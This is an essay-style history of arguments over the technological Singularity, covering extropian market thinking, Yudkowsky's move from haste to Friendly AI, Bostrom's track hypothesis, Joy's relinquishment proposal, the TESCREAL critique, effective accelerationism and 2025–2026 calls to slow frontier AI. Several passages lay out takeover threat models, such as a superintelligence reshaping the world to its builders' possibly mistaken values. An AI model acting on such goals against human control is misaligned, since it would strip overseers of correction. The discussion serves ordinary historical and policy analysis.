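People who thought a Singularity possible disagreed about what, if anything, to do about it. Vernor Vinge doubted in 1993 that people could prevent it. Advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages, he wrote, that outlawing them only ensures that "someone else will get them first". Many extropians trusted free people and markets to work out how to proceed. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to bring the Singularity about as soon as possible, but later came to fear it. Nick Bostrom thought the outcome would depend on the values of whoever built the first superintelligence. Bill Joy, a computer scientist from outside the movement, wanted researchers to give up some of their work.

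### Free people and markets

Max More's "Order Without Orderers", published in *Extropy* in 1991, made the case for spontaneous order. The economist Friedrich Hayek, who influenced the movement, had argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that prices let them coordinate without anyone knowing all of it. The same reasoning applies to a Singularity, because nobody knows which technology will arrive first or which uses of it will prove dangerous. A central authority would have to guess, and everyone would have to live with its mistakes, whereas independent groups can try different things and copy what works. People would also have reason to seize an authority strong enough to control all advanced research.

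In the 1998 debate, Alexander Chislenko hoped for a "free-market Society of Mind" in which many agents coordinate without coercion. He feared a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", named after the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs everyone it meets. He did not expect the better outcome to come about by itself, so he wanted research on contracts, game theory and secure communication. He was also designing a "Hypereconomy" in which software agents would trade information about what they valued. David Brin added that markets, like science and democracy, work only if people can hold one another to account, which requires open information. He also warned that a society that distrusts even its best institutions could fall apart before it reached any Singularity.

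Spontaneous order relies on trial and error, which is a weakness when a mistake could cause extinction. When an airline cuts corners and crashes a plane, other airlines learn from it, but nobody learns from a mistake that kills everyone. The extropian answer therefore suits More's Surge, in which people have years or decades to notice what is going wrong, much better than it suits what Yudkowsky called a "hard takeoff", a change within hours or weeks.

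More later proposed a way for society to weigh such risks. In 2004, after an online summit organised by the Extropy Institute, he drafted the Proactionary Principle as an alternative to the precautionary principle. A well-known 1998 version of the precautionary principle calls for precautions against an activity that threatens health or the environment even before scientists have fully established cause and effect. More objected that this ignores the harm done by going without a new technology. Under his principle, which places a high value on the freedom to innovate, regulators should judge risks by the available science rather than public fear, count the opportunities that a restriction would destroy, and keep any restriction in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm.

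Suppose a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year but has a 5 per cent chance of killing 50,000 people before doctors notice. Two more years of trials would prevent an expected 2,500 deaths, but 20,000 people the drug could have saved would die in the meantime, so the Proactionary Principle favours releasing it. If the 5 per cent chance were of killing everyone on Earth, the expected loss would be 400 million lives, and the same principle would favour delay. The principle therefore supports speed less strongly than its name suggests. Whether it favours hastening or delaying a Singularity depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to measure.

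### From believer to activist

The extropian Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991. A glossary that Yudkowsky posted to the Extropians list in December 2001 gives Plus's meaning as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". Yudkowsky (2000) had already redefined the word in *The Singularitarian Principles* to mean someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence "and who works to that end". He counted helping when an opportunity turns up as 25 per cent activism, looking for opportunities as 50 per cent, and creating them through full-scale planning as 80 per cent.

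Two of his other principles excluded people he did not want as singularitarians. The first was that the Singularity had to be a natural event that people bring about with technology, "something really cool that happens when we press a button". Singularitarians could privately believe that it would set off Armageddon, as long as they kept that belief out of the engineering. The second was that the Singularity had to be for everybody. Someone who hoped to become the first upload and leave everyone else behind was not a singularitarian, just as someone who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian. Singularitarians could even expect the machines to exterminate humanity, as long as they expected to die too.

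Yudkowsky wrote that the singularitarian movement came from transhumanism and extropianism and had inherited their individualism and dislike of authority. If every other singularitarian died in "a tragic trucking accident", he wrote, the last one would carry on alone. But he also concluded that humanity's best chance of survival lay in creating the Singularity as fast as possible, which does not follow from the idea of spontaneous order.

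His main argument was that AI had to come before nanotechnology, which he expected to lead to a very short war across the whole planet. He thought that somebody would sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also opposed waiting because about 150,000 people die every day, and he wanted his four grandparents to live to see the Singularity. Finally, he thought that only coercion could delay the research for long, and that coercion would drive it into secret laboratories run by rogue states or terrorists.

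He expected nanotechnology to cause a war, yet he refused to campaign against it. He gave several reasons for this principle of Nonsuppression. Some transhumanists feared AI as much as he feared nanotechnology, and if each group sabotaged the other, both would lose to people with less foresight. He also thought that fear would spread, and that a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would soon grow into a law against every advanced technology. He admitted that he did not know enough to choose which research to stop, since AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could supply. He did support limiting the spread of dangerous technologies once they existed, as governments do with nuclear weapons.

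The argument from daily deaths is weaker than it sounds. If the Singularity would end death, then at 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would mean about 55 million deaths, a little under 1 per cent of the people alive in 2000. Even someone who cares only about people now living should therefore accept a year's delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom counted future generations too. He concluded that, on a utilitarian view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

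### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky's SL4 email list gave the activists a place to discuss the Singularity without first having to defend the idea that one could happen. The name came from the top level of a "future shock" scale he published in 1999, which ranked people by how much future technology they could contemplate calmly. Level 0 was the technology of everyday life, and Level 4 was the Singularity. In 2000 he and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a seed AI.

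Maisonneuve's *The Intelligent Universe*, a 2010 magazine report, describes the early Institute as little more than the email list. The list's readers were futurists from transhumanist and extropian groups, along with a few AI researchers. Later the investor Peter Thiel helped fund the Institute, Ray Kurzweil joined its board, and more than 900 people came to its 2009 Singularity Summit in New York.

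Kurzweil was an awkward ally for Yudkowsky. According to Maisonneuve, Yudkowsky used to ask at Kurzweil's talks whether the Singularity would be good or bad and what people could do about it, and Kurzweil had no answer. Kurzweil thought the Singularity followed from a curve of technological progress. His 2005 book defined a singularitarian as anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. This definition requires no action, and it reached far more readers than Yudkowsky's, so in popular use the word moved back towards the meaning Plus had given it.

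### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Within about eight months of founding the Institute, Yudkowsky began to worry that high intelligence would not bring benevolence. His view had partly changed by the revised *Principles* of April 2001, where he wrote that he had once been sure a superintelligence would be super-ethical. He still thought this "probably true", but said the idea of Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". By December he defined a Friendly AI as one whose decisions benefit and do not harm humans, and which can become at least as philosophically enlightened as any mind derived from humans.

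The change undermined his case for haste. He had wanted superintelligence to arrive before the superweapon because a superintelligence could have a conscience. If a machine keeps whatever goals its builders give it, including mistaken ones, a superintelligence built in a hurry may itself be the superweapon. The Institute turned from building AI quickly to working out how anyone could build it safely, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

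Yudkowsky, who wrote the principle of Nonsuppression, now advocates one of the most severe forms of suppression that anyone has proposed for a technology. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems, and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air to enforce it. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

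His work had meanwhile helped to hasten AI. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, met Thiel through the Singularity Summit in 2010, and he became an early investor. Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in general AI, helped DeepMind to get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, but the connection with DeepMind does not depend on his account. It shows how hard it is to publicise a technology as overwhelmingly powerful without attracting people who want to build it.

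### Whose values the machine will have

Bostrom had suggested another way to influence the outcome in the 1998 debate. He called it the "track hypothesis", and it goes as follows:

1. Unless its builders make a serious mistake, a superintelligence will have their values.
2. It will not change its most fundamental values later, because becoming more intelligent does not make a mind rebel against them.
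3. Its technology will let it rearrange the world to suit those values.
4. The world will therefore move towards whatever state contains the most of what the machine values, such as pleasure, and will stay there.

Bostrom compared the possible futures to tracks, each with a fixed destination. He offered this hypothesis mainly as a method of prediction. If it is true, though, people can affect where the world ends up only before the first superintelligence takes control, and the best way to do so is to influence the values of whoever will build it.

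The hypothesis works best if there is only one superintelligence, as Bostrom suspected there might be. Several with different values would have to fight or bargain, and the result might match none of their aims. The hypothesis also treats a mistake by the builders as an exception. Yudkowsky came to think that a mistake was the most likely outcome, because nobody knew how to put any chosen set of values into a machine. If builders can reliably pass on their values, the urgent problem is political, because the public has an interest in who the builders are, but if they cannot, even the most admirable builders should not go ahead.

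People at the Institute liked to use the example of Gandhi and the pill. The reporter for Maisonneuve objected on political grounds that the machine's values would be set not by Gandhi but by people like Kurzweil, who advised the American defence department, and by whoever funded the work. When the reporter described some destructive alliances between people and machines, the Institute's president, Michael Vassar, dismissed them as anthropomorphism. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had spoken at an earlier Summit, replied that "software is political."

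### Joy's call to stop

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products can copy themselves. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large organisation, but a small group with the right knowledge might one day release a self-copying machine or an engineered plague, and a single accident could cause a catastrophe. The only realistic alternative Joy saw was what he called relinquishment, by which he meant that researchers should give up the most dangerous technologies and, where necessary, stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States, which renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries.

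More replied the same year, in "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future", that Joy's proposal was unworkable, and also wrong because it would keep treatments from people who were ill or ageing. Damien Broderick had already responded differently to such fears in the 1998 debate, warning that people who put off thinking about the Spike because it seemed too frightening or silly would lose the chance to keep their "hands on the reins". He wanted public argument about where the technologies should go. He also believed that each step towards the Spike would pay for itself, so stopping it would mean banning profitable products as well as sinister experiments.

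Joy's precedent supports both sides. More than 180 countries have joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and very few are now suspected of making them. But the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Advanced AI may be easier to police than Joy's examples, because training the strongest systems takes enormous data centres and chips that only a few factories can make, whereas a biological weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant. But research into better algorithms is harder to detect and gradually reduces the hardware needed.

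### Whether talk of inevitability takes away the choice

Michael Anissimov, who helped organise the Singularity Summits, wrote that for better or worse "there probably is no choice" about taking part in the revolution, as Maisonneuve reports. He meant that a superintelligence would affect everyone, whether they liked it or not. Critics also take such remarks to mean that the public has no say in whether anyone builds one.

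Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, explain how the belief that the Singularity is inevitable could be self-fulfilling. They trace this belief to Vinge, who in 1983 considered the Singularity more certain than the technical means of reaching it, and in 1993 added the human desire for competitive advantage as a reason to expect it. Anyone convinced that a rival will build superintelligence has a strong motive to build it first, and the rival can then cite that effort as a reason to hurry. They argue that if general AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe it is. They want historians, philosophers and political theorists to help judge such forecasts, which depend on assumptions about history that computer scientists have no special ability to check.

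Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, interviewed the philosopher Émile Torres, who began as a critic of transhumanism in the mid-2000s. Torres then decided that the technologies were coming anyway and opposing them was pointless, so it would be better to join the transhumanists and help the project go well. Torres has since become one of the movement's fiercest opponents.

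The movement's doctrine was more careful than its slogans. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky classed the Singularity as a natural event that happens because people make it happen, rather than a destiny that happens whatever anyone does. But he also thought that any species that survives long enough will eventually create a superintelligence. Even if he was right, there is still a great deal to decide, including when to create one, who should do it and what tests should come first. Fisher and Severini show that belief in inevitability can drive a race, but not that there would be no race without it, since companies would still have profits to compete for.

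### The TESCREAL critique

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a broader accusation against seven movements, which they named "TESCREAL" after the movements' initials: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (which hopes to spread mind through the universe), rationalism (the community formed around Yudkowsky's later writing), effective altruism (which tries to use evidence to do the most good) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future). In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argued that these ideas motivate much of the effort to build general AI and are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They wrote that the old prejudices about race, class and disability survive in that effort, that its systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that its leaders use the language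 of "safety" to escape accountability. They urged researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead, arguing that nobody can test a system meant to do everything.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's distinction between two waves of eugenics. In the first, governments and reformers tried to improve the population by controlling who had children, and many American states sterilised people by force. The second began when genetic engineering raised the prospect of producing "better" people within a generation, through the choices of individuals and parents. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in the second wave. One link between the waves is Julian Huxley, who used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later.

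Other evidence comes from the Extropians list itself, where in 1996 Bostrom, then a graduate student, wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear the claim. In January 2023, after learning that someone had found the message, he apologised for it and repudiated it. The message shows that a member who later became influential could write this to the list. It is not evidence that extropian philosophy led him to write it, and Huxley's career does not show what later transhumanists believed when they used his word.

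The critique is stronger where it does not depend on where the ideas came from. In the interview with Sirius, Torres accepted that altering embryos to prevent terrible diseases could be permissible, but asked what criteria anyone would use to call a further change an improvement. Extropians reply that individuals should choose for themselves. This principle rules out forced sterilisation, but it does not settle what parents may choose for a child, or what happens to people whose bodies most parents would choose to avoid.

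Torres also claimed that "existential risk" was originally defined as anything that might prevent a posthuman civilisation. Bostrom's 2002 paper defined it more broadly, as the end of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent loss of its potential. But one of his categories of existential risk is a future in which humans survive without ever becoming posthuman, so Torres has a point about the assumptions behind the idea.

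Sirius, who edited a transhumanist magazine in the late 2000s, objected that people in the movement had talked mostly about living longer and hardly ever about trillions of future minds. When he warned his colleagues that he was "a leftist with a libertarian streak", one of them doubted that his own politics were even that libertarian. Torres agreed that transhumanists vary, citing the democratic socialist James Hughes, but answered that the worst strands had become the most influential. Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh had accused the critics of building a conspiracy theory out of loose connections. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all.

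The label helps explain how the first companies that aimed at general AI began. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, won a prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch and spoke at its Summits. The label is much less useful for explaining the present race, in which Torres concedes that profit is also a motive. It also groups together people who want opposite things. Torres's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traces AI's "boosters and doomers" to a common origin. Both expect AI to transform everything, but a government choosing between speeding AI up and banning it needs to know where they differ.

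### Accelerationists and the calls for a slower pace

The boosters got a name in 2022, when anonymous writers on Twitter launched "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, to taunt effective altruists. One of them, known as Beff Jezos, turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The founders argued that life and markets tend to capture and use ever more energy, that intelligence speeds this up, and that nobody should try to slow it down. They declared no special loyalty to biological life, whereas most extropians had wanted above all to stay alive themselves.

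Effective accelerationism seems like extropianism without its caution, but its documented sources are mixed. Its best-known text is "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023 by the investor Marc Andreessen, which calls the precautionary principle an enemy and says that slowing AI will lead to deaths. Andreessen took the phrase "the techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, a British philosopher who was writing about a "technocapital singularity" in 1994. The manifesto's list of "patron saints" includes Land, Hayek and Kurzweil but not Max More. Its trust in markets may therefore have come directly from Hayek, as the extropians' did, rather than through the extropians.

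In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. That October the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The second condition addresses the complaint about inevitability by giving the public a veto.

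In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, called for restraint in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match it, and that Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." The same month NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone.

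Others refused to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, although his company had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, on the day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

Amodei's proposals test Vinge's claim that restraint only gives someone else the advantage. A company loses little of its lead by admitting evaluators, which may be why this was the step that Anthropic and OpenAI could promise without waiting for anyone else. Slowing down together is harder, because each company gains by cheating and competition law in many countries restricts what rivals may agree to. The leading companies would also benefit from a slowdown that kept others from catching up, so their support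 is weaker evidence of danger than a warning from someone who gave up a salary to make it. Evaluators can tell the public what they find, but they cannot stop a company unless it has agreed in advance to obey them or a law compels it to.
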